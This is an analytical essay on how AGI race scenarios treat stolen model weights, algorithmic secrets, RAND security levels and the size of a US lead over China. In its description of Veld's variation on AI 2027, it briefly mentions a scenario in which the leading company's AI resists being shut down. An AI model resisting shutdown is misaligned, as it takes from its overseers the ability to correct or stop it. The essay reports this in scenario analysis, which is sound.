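# How AGI race scenarios treat stolen model weights and the length of a lead

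## What the scenarios assume about leads and theft, and how a lead is measured

An AI race scenario is a story with dated events in which developers, usually an American and a Chinese one, compete to build AI that can do AI research by itself. Some writers use these stories to forecast, others to warn or to argue for a policy. In each story, such AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Takeoff is the period in which AI improves this way until it is far above human ability, a level that writers in the field call superintelligence. People who expect a fast takeoff often call it an "intelligence explosion". A developer that enters takeoff a few months before its rival may come out far ahead, so the plots depend on how far ahead the leader is and whether the rival can copy what the leader has.

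Five scenarios have shaped much of this discussion:

- Situational Awareness is a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He meant it as a warning that American labs were about to leak the makings of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to the Chinese state.
- AI 2027, from April 2025, is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It runs month by month to two alternative endings, and the authors give their goal as "predictive accuracy".
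- The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on AI 2027 by Steven Veld, written with help from the group behind the original. He explores what happens if the leading American company has close domestic rivals and its AI resists being shut down.
- Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, is a policy argument from one of the leading American developers. It sets two futures side by side to make the case for tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models.
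- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and released in July 2026, is a recommendation. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

How to read each lead depends on the scenario's purpose. *AI 2027* puts the Chinese leader about six months behind, a best guess that anyone can check against events. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is the lead it thinks the United States could secure by adopting policies Anthropic favors, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs it describes. Veld kept the dates of *AI 2027* to see the effect of changing a few other things, so his 2027 is not a new forecast. *Plan A* stipulates that America makes only good choices, while every other country acts in its own interests, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

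AI 2027 and Veld's variation share two invented names: OpenBrain for the leading American developer and DeepCent for the leading Chinese one.

### Four ways for a rival to catch up

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further. Weight theft means copying the file without the developer's permission. The American research organization RAND (2024) focused on weights in its study of lab security because they combine everything that went into the model, including the data, the algorithmic improvements and the compute (processing power). According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the file, and enough compute to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent for about 750 words of text.

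Stolen weights don't come with chips or the full recipe for the next model. For this reason, Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China. He worried about the theft of a later model that could do AI research, because a thief could use it to work on the missing recipe.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that fell a year behind on algorithms would need nearly three times the chips to make up for it.

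Secrets are also much easier to take than weights. Some can be passed on in a brief conversation or read off a screen, and employees who change jobs take them along. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, puts the important secrets at about one kilobyte a month and the weights at two terabytes. (He calls this a difference of about a million times, but by his figures it is two billion.) A thief who takes secrets still needs chips, staff and months of training to produce a model. In AI 2027, Russian spies routinely steal American secrets but gain little from them, because Russia has no large AI project in which to use them.

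Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires no break-in. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American developers and collect the answers in bulk. The method copies part of the stronger model's ability without its weights, though Anthropic says that doing it well requires a certain minimum amount of compute. Outsiders are also limited to querying models that the developer sells. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best model for internal research, so a rival that relies on distillation can query only the older products.

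The last route is for the developer to give the weights away by releasing an open-weight model, which anyone may download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. People who download it get what a thief would get, including the ability to strip out the safeguards, but not necessarily the recipe for making it. Publishing weights limits how far behind a competitor with enough chips can fall, because it can always use the best published model.

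It also works in both directions, since the leader can study what the follower publishes. Dean expected Chinese companies to stay open as long as they trailed, reasoning that they had little to give away that the Americans lacked. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the Chinese companies seemed to be turning away from openness and keeping their best models to themselves. The release of K3 two months later fits Dean's expectation better.

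The difference between weights and algorithmic secrets matters for cooperation as well as for theft. Kokotajlo, presenting *Plan A* in Axios' *First look* (2026), said that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Under such a deal, companies would disclose much of what they now guard as algorithmic secrets, but they would still have to secure the weights.

### Calendar lead and research lead

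A lead is how far the follower trails in calendar time. If DeepCent now has the abilities that OpenBrain had six months ago, OpenBrain's lead is six months. Developers use models internally before they release them, so comparing released products can give a different figure from comparing the best models inside each company. Dean was comparing the best internal models when he put China six months behind.

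Calendar time does not show how much research separates the two sides, so AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster a developer makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week with AI help yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for all the time research takes, including waiting for experiments to finish as well as thinking and coding.

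The research lead then follows from a multiplication:

research lead = calendar lead × the leader's average multiplier over that period

With a multiplier of 1, a two-month lead equals two months of ordinary research. With a multiplier of 25, it equals 50 months, a little over four years. Multipliers climb quickly in these scenarios, so the calculation has to use the average over the lead. If the leader's multiplier rose steadily from 5 to 25 during the two months, the average would be 15 and the research lead would be 30 months.

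How long the follower needs to cover that ground depends on its own multiplier. Without useful AI help, it would take the full 50 months to reach the leader's current position. At a multiplier of 5 it would take ten months, and at 25 it would take two. Stealing a model that can do research is therefore much more serious than stealing a chatbot, because it moves the follower up to the stolen model's level and also speeds up its progress from there. The follower may still progress more slowly than the leader, because experiments need compute and a thief with fewer chips will wait longer for results.

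The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, but models also improve because compute grows. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms. If that split is right and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a multiplier of 25 makes overall progress 13 times as fast (half of 25 plus half of 1). Two months would then be worth 26 months of progress at the old rate, about half of the 50 months you would get by applying the multiplier to all progress.

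The authors also point out that the multiplier is a relative speed. Suppose that unaided researchers halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress hit diminishing returns and physical limits. After that, even a huge multiplier would produce very little. "Four years of research" therefore measures effort, and the progress it yields depends on how much is left to find.

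### The five security levels

Whether a rival can steal the weights depends on how strong an attack the developer can withstand. RAND's study sorts attacks into five classes and defines a security level for each (SL1 to SL5), which is the protection needed to keep the weights safe from that class of attack. The figures below come from Dean's summary, which gives no team size for the lowest two levels.

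| Level | Attacker | Budget, up to | Duration | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Days | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers acting on opportunity | $10,000 | Weeks | – |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders, industrial spies | $1 million | Months | About 10 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | A year | About 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

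The levels describe operations rather than countries, and a state capable of a level-5 operation will mount one only rarely, against whatever its leaders care about most. A scenario writer therefore has to assume something about politics in Beijing as well as security at the labs in San Francisco. The budgets can also mislead. RAND notes that states reuse hacking tools, so one more operation costs far less than the full capability behind it.

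RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a review of published sources. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do and much less about the two strongest classes, the ones that matter in a race between states.

Dean made the definition stricter for AI 2027. To qualify for a level, a developer must have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by that class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. He also set up a separate scale for secrets, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later did in a different way. A company's levels for weights and secrets can differ widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on secrets. When a scenario puts a company at SL3, it is worth checking which scale the author means.

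### Three questions for every scenario

Discussions of the race often fail to separate three questions: whether theft happens, and if so, what the rival takes and when; how long the lead lasts; and how much the lead benefits the side that has it. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that a stolen automated researcher would erase America's advantage and leave its labs with no lead to use for safety. This argument could fail at three points. The theft may fail, the thief may lack the chips to turn the model into fast research, or the leader may never have meant to use its lead for safety.

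The five scenarios show that whether weights are stolen does not by itself determine the size of a lead. In Veld's story, China steals weights twice. In the worse of Anthropic's two futures, nobody steals any, but Chinese labs still narrow the gap to a few months through distillation and American chips that they smuggle, rent abroad or buy under looser export rules. *Plan A* largely removes the need for a lead, because each government can inspect the other's data centers and would see an attempt to pull ahead.

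A lead may be valuable in two ways. It may help the leader's research, if its better AI lets it pull away faster than the follower can catch up. It may also help with safety, by giving the leader time to slow down and test its systems. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for this and that one to two months would leave none. But the follower gains ground while the leader tests, so the leader cannot use the same lead for safety and still have it afterwards.

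Military power is the most disputed part. Aschenbrenner held that even a few months' lead on superintelligence could be decisive in war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that AI development has no finish line and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. The comparison is fair in calendar time, and four years is longer than any lead Anthropic hopes for. Someone who expects AI to speed up research 25-fold would answer that two months could then hold as much research as those four years did. But an army might not be able to use that research within two months, since weapons still have to be manufactured.

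## Situational Awareness: theft on the eve of automated research

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors. By his own account, which Dubach (2026) retells in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the company dismissed him in the spring of 2024 after he sent its board a memo about security. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the details. He published Situational Awareness that June. Its warning about leaks to China is urgent because its central forecast is that AI may be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

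### Why America would start years ahead

Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness starts with an estimate that better algorithms make training about 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) more efficient every year. At that rate, a lab two years ahead on algorithms needs a tenth of its rival's compute for the same result, and a lab four years ahead needs a hundredth. He expected American labs to be "years ahead" by default and thought their unpublished methods would be worth having 10 to 100 times more compute, the equivalent of a two-to-four-year lead.

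The rate is fairly uncontroversial and close to the one in RAND's later study of algorithmic secrets. The size of the lead is harder to defend. Aschenbrenner himself noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large had reached roughly GPT-4's level a little over a year after GPT-4 came out.

Aschenbrenner thought the gap was small because labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, so anyone with enough money and chips could use the published methods to build a decent model. By 2024 the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, so he expected the gaps to widen between countries and between closed and open models.

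He also thought the labs were about to hit a "data wall". They were running out of internet text to train on, and past that point more compute would not produce a better model. They would need new methods in which models learn by trial and error or from data that other models generate, and American labs were working on these methods as he wrote. A rival without them would be unable to build better models, however many chips it had.

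Aschenbrenner considered leaks a bigger problem than chip sales. He guessed that American export controls roughly tripled the cost of compute for Chinese labs. By his own estimate of algorithmic progress, a year's worth of leaked secrets would cancel out that increase.

### How the lead would disappear

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and few internal barriers. Staff kept sensitive material on commercial cloud services and talked about it at parties in San Francisco. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper to offer them jobs.

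The secrets would be useful to China because it could supply the chips and electricity itself. In the China chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner sums up China's path as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He reckoned that Huawei's AI chips gave a third to half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, and he thought China could afford the difference. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

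Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese labs could use stolen methods, despite the objection that a thief would lack the know-how engineers pick up on the job. He says these labs already have the practical skill to run large training projects. They would lack the recipe, such as the model's architecture and the right ratios of data to compute, but someone could explain that in an hour's call.

"Situational Awareness" ranked secrets above weights for the near term because secrets keep their value. GPT-4's weights would soon be obsolete, but a training method invented in 2024 could be used in every later model, and a leak could not be undone. The essay concluded that labs needed to protect their secrets to the highest standard years before their weights would need the same protection. Labs still had to start work on weight security at once, since it would require new hardware and differently designed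 data centers.

Aschenbrenner thought leaked secrets were the most likely way for China to stay in the race, but he feared the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights more. China could run the weights on its own chips and start an intelligence explosion, even if its models had been far behind the day before. "Any lead the US had would vanish," he wrote. He thought China might then skip the safety precautions an American project would take, which would force the Americans to hurry as well.

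The timing makes this theft worse than an earlier one. *Summary of Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a forum post, gives Aschenbrenner's estimate that going from AGI to vastly superhuman AI would take about one year. A thief who stole the weights at the start of that year would have the model needed for the progress that follows. The weights would also be more exposed. Aschenbrenner expected labs to run automated researchers during takeoff on the large fleets of chips they now use to serve customers. Copies of the weights would then sit in many data centers, which he worried would be less well protected than the ones used for training.

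### Why one to two years and not one to two months

In Aschenbrenner's view, the safety margin from a lead of one to two years would let the United States spend an extra six months in the middle of takeoff on alignment research (work on getting AI to do what its developers intend). The United States could also pause to work out defenses if someone invented a new weapon of mass destruction. With a lead of only one to two months, it could do neither without falling behind.

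He also expected a long lead to help with diplomacy. Once China saw that it would lose, it would accept safety rules in exchange for a share of the benefits and a promise that America would leave it alone. He thought no treaty would hold in a close race, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it, but *Plan A* is based on the opposite view.

These are judgments about how much time safety work needs, and he gives no calculation for them. He also skips the range in between, which matters because AI 2027 starts with China about six months behind. His six-month delay would use up all of that lead. (The military case for a long lead is separate: he compares one to three years on superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.)

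### What his evidence supports

Most of the evidence in Situational Awareness concerns whether a state could steal from an AI lab. Aschenbrenner lists what governments and less capable hackers have already done, including breaking into iPhones with only a phone number, altering Google's source code, taking 22 million security clearance files from the US government and getting into an atomic weapons program not connected to the internet. He also cites the FBI director's statement that China's hacking operation is larger than those of every other major nation combined.

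The most specific case is Linwei Ding, a Google employee whose arrest the US attorney general announced a few months before the essay appeared. According to the indictment, Ding pasted data from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Google did not notice at the time. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer, so he took this as a bad sign for the rest. But Ding was an insider, and he took code and, apparently, chip designs rather than the weights of a leading model.

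Google DeepMind had also published a security scale from 0 to 4 and placed itself at 0. Aschenbrenner reads the scale as saying that a lab needs level 3 to keep out a state like North Korea, and level 4 to have a chance against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The numbers differ from RAND's SL1 to SL5, but DeepMind explains how the two scales correspond. The self-rating is strong evidence about DeepMind's security in 2024, since a company has little reason to understate its own security.

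Aschenbrenner's most direct support for his forecast about weights is also the hardest to check. An unnamed security expert told him that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a private crash program to protect them. The expert thought that reducing the odds of theft below 10% would take something like a government project. Aschenbrenner also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was already downloading all American AI research every night.

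All of this makes theft believable. None of it shows that theft would erase a lead, and in 2024 nobody could have had data on that, because no lab had an automated researcher to steal. The claim rests on a chain of reasoning:

- The stolen model can do research without the American staff who built it.
- China has enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas.
- It can put the model to work within weeks or months.
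- The Americans, who have the same model and may have more chips, don't pull away again in the meantime.

If the first three hold, the two sides are level when China gets the model running. Whether they stay level depends on the fourth, about which Aschenbrenner is more cautious than his line about a vanishing lead suggests. He writes that matching American models "might be enough" for China to win.

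Aschenbrenner offers one historical case in which secrecy affected a race. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements on graphite, a material for controlling nuclear reactions. The next year a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against, so the German bomb project chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive mistake. The case supports his view that a single technical result can be worth hiding. It is less relevant to stolen weights, which would give a thief a working product rather than a missing fact.

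However, another of Aschenbrenner's examples shows that a determined follower with plenty of compute can close a gap without stealing anything, in which case better security would not preserve the lead. OpenAI looked far ahead when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but a year and a half later Google was a serious competitor. Aschenbrenner uses this example to warn against writing off China.

### His replies to two objections

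*Situational Awareness* recommends that data centers have no connection to outside networks and be guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in sealed rooms like those used for classified material, and the National Security Agency would regularly try to break in to test the security. An obvious objection is that these measures would slow American labs so much that they would lose the lead anyway.

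Aschenbrenner replies that this confuses the interest of one lab with that of the country. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown loses ground to its American competitors, so no lab wants to go first. If every lab accepts the slowdown, research runs at 90 percent of full speed, but the country keeps the resulting advantage, which it would otherwise lose because everything leaks. He adds that the government will eventually demand strict security, and that labs will lose less time if they build it up gradually.

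The comparison between 90 percent and zero assumes that labs leak everything now and would leak nothing afterwards. His point can still hold with less extreme numbers, since a 10 percent slowdown that stopped all leaks would be worthwhile if more than a tenth of the advantage would otherwise leak. But no measure stops every leak, because people carry secrets in their heads, and the slowdown could easily exceed 10 percent in a lab that has to work in sealed rooms. His better evidence is that quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

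Aschenbrenner does not think labs need the strictest security measures immediately. In 2024 he believed that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped what AGI would mean and was not spending accordingly. In his view, labs had some time because their security only had to stay ahead of the effort China was actually making.

The other objection is that American labs would stay ahead even after a leak because they are faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner answers that China may build data centers faster and take fewer precautions, so having equally good models could be enough for it to win. Even if America finished first, its lead might be only a month or two, which would leave no time for safety. And whatever China can steal, Russia, Iran and North Korea may be able to steal as well. Of these three replies, only the first depends on how much compute China can assemble.

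Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the 2027 date instead. He argued that language models could not reason and might never stop making things up, and that if AGI were a decade away, governments would have no need for desperate measures. Newer models have made much of his technical evidence out of date. His point about timing still matters, but a later date could either reduce or increase the risk of theft, since it gives labs more time to build proper security and spies more time to collect secrets.

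### How the forecasts looked in 2026

Several people graded the essay as its deadlines approached. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude check the main claims in March and had Google's Gemini criticize the results twice. A forum writer called Edison published *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) in June. Edison also used Claude to gather evidence, and estimates that more than 30 percent of the text is AI-generated. Because Edison drew on Harris's work, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be.

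Harris's evaluation finds that Aschenbrenner got most of the specifics about China right, including its progress with older chip technology, its advantage in building power plants and its government's growing interest in AI. It faults him for not foreseeing that Chinese labs would innovate on their own. Commenters on the post were more critical. One, huw, saw no arms race, only Chinese labs that distilled American models and were years away from a capable chip. Harris posted a reply from Claude, which said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made real advances in model design, though the role of distillation was still disputed.

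JoshYou, another commenter, took a position between the two. He thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but he saw little sign of the huge national buildout that Aschenbrenner had warned about. Chinese spending was small by American standards, and Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. If China does not outbuild the United States, it will have fewer chips to run a stolen AI researcher, and the Americans will have a better chance of pulling ahead again.

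Edison graded as "Wrong" the prediction that open models would fade and that secret algorithms would give America a durable advantage, and considered it the clearest miss. Edison put the best Chinese models only three to six months behind the American leaders. The grade would go back to "Open" if the gap widened past about 18 months for two generations in a row, or if open models turned out to owe much of their performance to distillation and developers found a lasting way to block it. One commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors were clearly betting on closed ones. Edison conceded that the margin was not huge but held that if a nearly equal model is available for download months later, locking down the labs "buys time, not denial".

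The grade oversimplifies Aschenbrenner's forecast. He wrote that a few American labs would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and he expected the secrets to leak. A small gap in 2026 could mean either that secret algorithms were never much of an advantage, or that they were a real advantage and China obtained them. To tell which, you would need to know how the Chinese labs caught up.

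Dubach says Chinese labs relied on published papers and reverse engineering, so "Situational Awareness" was right that the technology would spread but wrong about how. If so, security would not have stopped them. But Dubach also says Aschenbrenner predicted that China would catch up by stealing weights, which isn't quite fair, since Aschenbrenner thought the weights of 2024 were hardly worth stealing. And a lab that could work from published papers may also have had help from secrets.

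Aschenbrenner forecast that the labs would leak the key breakthroughs by mid-2026. Harris's evaluation counts this forecast as correct. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), also counts it as correct because Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, but that is a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's. Claude's main example in the discussion was Ding's conviction in January 2026, but Ding took the files before the essay appeared, so his case cannot confirm a forecast about the two years after it.

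The commenter huw pointed out that nobody had seen a Chinese state cyberattack aimed at weights or algorithmic secrets, but another commenter, Linch, doubted that we should expect to have seen one yet. Aschenbrenner's own list supports Linch's doubt, since he says that the unknown software flaws found by state hackers take seven years on average to come to light. The deadline for the forecast about leaks has passed, but public evidence can't settle whether it was right, so it is best left ungraded.

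Aschenbrenner now has a financial stake in part of his forecast. He runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, and Dubach notes that his policy advocacy could move markets in the fund's favor. According to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, he told investors in November 2026 that the fund had lost 65 percent in the third quarter and that "full-on superintelligence" would arrive in 2028. His stake is a reason to check his dates against other people's, but it doesn't affect whether a lab can keep its weights safe.

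In the same letter, he estimates that AI has sped up algorithmic progress to two to three times its former pace, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, an article for the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (晓静, 2026). At that rate, a six-month lead is worth 12 to 18 months of algorithmic research at the old pace. He expects 2027 to bring about three years' worth of AI progress at the 2024 rate, with a range of two to six. If he is right, the labs are close to the point at which he argued in 2024 that protecting their weights would become as urgent as protecting their secrets. Harjas made the same case about today's labs in December 2026 and concluded that they should stop pushing the frontier until they can defend against theft by a state.

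## AI 2027: how the theft of Agent-2 was forecast

Aschenbrenner warned that China might steal an automated AI researcher just before takeoff. AI 2027 sets such a theft in February 2027 and describes what leads up to it and how the United States responds. The reasoning is in Romeo Dean's security supplement, one of several published with the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander writes that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

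### The theft in the story

In early 2026, OpenBrain's security is at level 2 on RAND's scale, typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees. Its new model, Agent-1, speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 percent, so a thief would gain a research tool as well as a product. By mid-year OpenBrain has reached level 3, which should keep out criminal gangs but not a determined state.

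Chinese intelligence has had spies inside OpenBrain for years. They regularly pass on algorithmic secrets, but copying the weights is much more complex. The Chinese services think they may manage it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders could take Agent-1 now, but they decide to wait for a better model, at the risk of losing access. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, and it keeps the model for internal use.

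In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to government officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability. The President decides against major action for now and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract. These come too late to stop China, whose leaders order the theft. With an insider's help, the attackers copy the whole model in under two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer early in the morning, and OpenBrain's leaders alert the White House. Russia tries to steal the model too, but it starts late and has not infiltrated the right places.

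The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and makes preventing another theft their top priority. It also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models has to get a security clearance within two months. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps sending secrets to Beijing until the government wiretaps employees in August.

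### What the forecast counts as secure

Dean's standard for weights is a 95 percent chance of stopping a theft that takes under two months, so a company that stops nine in ten attempts by a state agency doesn't qualify for level 4. The forecast puts OpenBrain at level 3, which means the company can't reliably keep China out, but the rating doesn't show how likely China is to get in. Even a company that qualifies for level 4 would have about a one in four chance of losing its weights within a year if it faced one attempt every two months, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success.

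Because of the two-month limit, the size of the model matters too. A larger file takes longer to copy over the same connection, so a company can move up the scale by training a bigger model or by restricting the connections out of its data centers. Dean expects the leading model to grow until April 2027 and then shrink, as AI researchers find ways to do more with smaller models. He also lists how fast a thief would have to move the data. By his definition, that should be the size divided by two months, but two of the six rates don't match:

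| Date | Model size (TB) | Listed rate (TB per month) | Size divided by two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dec 2025 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Dec 2026 | 8 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Apr 2027 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Aug 2027 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Dec 2027 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At the listed rates, copying the model would take four months in December 2025 and a little over three in December 2026. Another version of the table starts at 2 terabytes with the same listed rate, so its first row is also wrong. The errors probably don't matter much, because Dean gives no formula for turning transfer rates into security levels and seems to have set the levels by judgment.

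The story and the supplement also give different sizes for the stolen file. AI 2027 puts it at about 3 terabytes, while the supplement's table puts the leading model at 8 to 10 terabytes around that time. The difference matters little for the February theft, since the attackers could copy 10 terabytes in under seven hours at the speed in the story. It matters more for the claim that large files protect later models.

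For secrets, Dean keeps the five classes of attacker but measures the loss differently. He imagines ranking everything a company learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes. To qualify for a level, the company must have a 95 percent chance of leaking no more than 1 kilobyte of this material. One kilobyte is about a paragraph of text, which an employee could memorize.

### From level 2 to level 5

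The forecast runs from December 2024 to December 2027. Dean gives the levels to one decimal place to show progress toward the next level. He also estimates how many OpenBrain employees can see the most useful secrets and how many of those employees are leaking them to China.

| Date | OpenBrain, weights | OpenBrain, secrets | DeepCent, weights | OpenBrain staff with access | Leaking to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
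| Dec 2024 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Dec 2025 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| Dec 2026 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Apr 2027 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 300 | 3 |
| Aug 2027 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 200 | 1 |
| Dec 2027 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 0 |

Companies stay at level 2 through 2025 because they have little reason to improve their security. Dean assumed about 1,000 people at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic worked with the weights every day, which made insiders hard to stop. He thought the companies gained more from easy access than from locking the weights away. DeepSeek's open models were also close enough to the best American ones to make theft seem less damaging. Companies have more reason to improve their security in 2026, because models begin to speed up AI research and the American lead becomes more valuable.

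After the theft, the government helps OpenBrain get from security level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. AI takes over much of the research, so the company can cut the number of people who see its secrets from 2,000 to 100. DeepCent gets to level 5 for weights a few months sooner because its work is concentrated at one site and fear of American sabotage made it start earlier.

The supplement's table has OpenBrain reaching level 5 for secrets in December 2027, but the text puts this in 2028, after another three to six months of moving researchers and cutting network connections.

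Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of the staff with access are compromised at first, rising to 1 percent in 2026. He bases the starting rate on the Manhattan Project, where he gives roughly the same rate for the 1,000 most important people. He also asked a small group of workshop participants whether 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after government screening. They put the chance at 51 percent. A rate of 0.5 percent would imply 63 percent if each person's risk were independent. On these estimates, the spy who lasts until August is about as likely as not.

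Level 5 is the most doubtful part of the path. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage describes security doomers as people who think nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this view reasonable, since attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, but he thinks weights in particular are worth defending. Even people who think level 5 is achievable may expect it to take much longer than Dean does. The summary of a forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says it could take five years of research and development. Dean's 12-month estimate depends on very capable AI doing much of the security work, which an estimate based on human effort would leave out.

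### Two small polls

Several of the forecast's numbers come from anonymous polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 27 of the 30 people at a session in Berkeley answered three questions:

- 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.
- 17 agreed that no company would reach level 5 for its weights unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Five were neutral and five disagreed.
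- Only six agreed that an entire leading AI project could reach level 5 in under six months if the government made this its top defense priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Six were neutral and 15 disagreed.

The 78 percent is the share of respondents who expected a theft, not the probability of one. Respondents who put the chance at 55 percent and at 99 percent would both have agreed. Even if the 27 respondents had been a random sample of security experts, the share among all such experts could be anywhere from about 59 to 89 percent. They weren't a random sample, and people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than their colleagues do. The question also covered theft by any state, at any date up to the end of 2029. The result therefore supports the idea that a theft is likely at some point, but it is weak evidence about whether China will take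 the best American model in February 2027.

In January 2025, Dean asked a group on Zoom for probabilities. He mentions ten participants but also reports a 90 percent response rate, so perhaps only nine answered. His forecast goes further than the group's on discovering a theft and on reaching level 5 before 2028, but not on the speed of the government's response. One of the questions below mentions Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions.

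| Question | Group's answer | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals leading US weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | Yes, within four weeks |
| If the government learns that China stole an AI that solves all of Cybench, will it urgently raise security to level 5 within six months? | 32.8% | Level 5 takes about 12 months |
| Will the Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, meet level 5 before 2028? | 41.5% | The leading US project reaches level 5 for weights around the end of 2027 |

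Dean raised the first answer "slightly", because the government would be watching AI more closely if it were advancing this fast. He raised the answer about Stargate, a huge American data center project, for a similar reason. Raising them makes sense, because some of the group presumably expected slower progress and might have given higher numbers if he had told them to assume the scenario's pace. But he doesn't explain how large the adjustments should be, and each one is just enough to produce the event required for the scenario.

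The change to the Stargate answer is the hardest to defend. The question was about a single cluster, but the forecast applies the answer to the whole leading American project, which Dean describes as much more spread out than China's. Securing the whole project should be harder than securing one cluster, which is a reason to lower the number.

He accepted the group's doubts that six months was enough time for the government to respond, and doubled it to 12. The November poll also suggests that six months is too short, but he didn't ask about 12 months in either poll.

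The exact percentages mean very little, and the poll doesn't support a more precise reading of 46.9 percent than "about even." If the percentages are averages of ten answers, one person who switched from 20 to 80 percent would move the result by six points. Dean hasn't published the individual answers, so you can't tell whether everyone was near 47 percent or half the group was confident and the other half wasn't.

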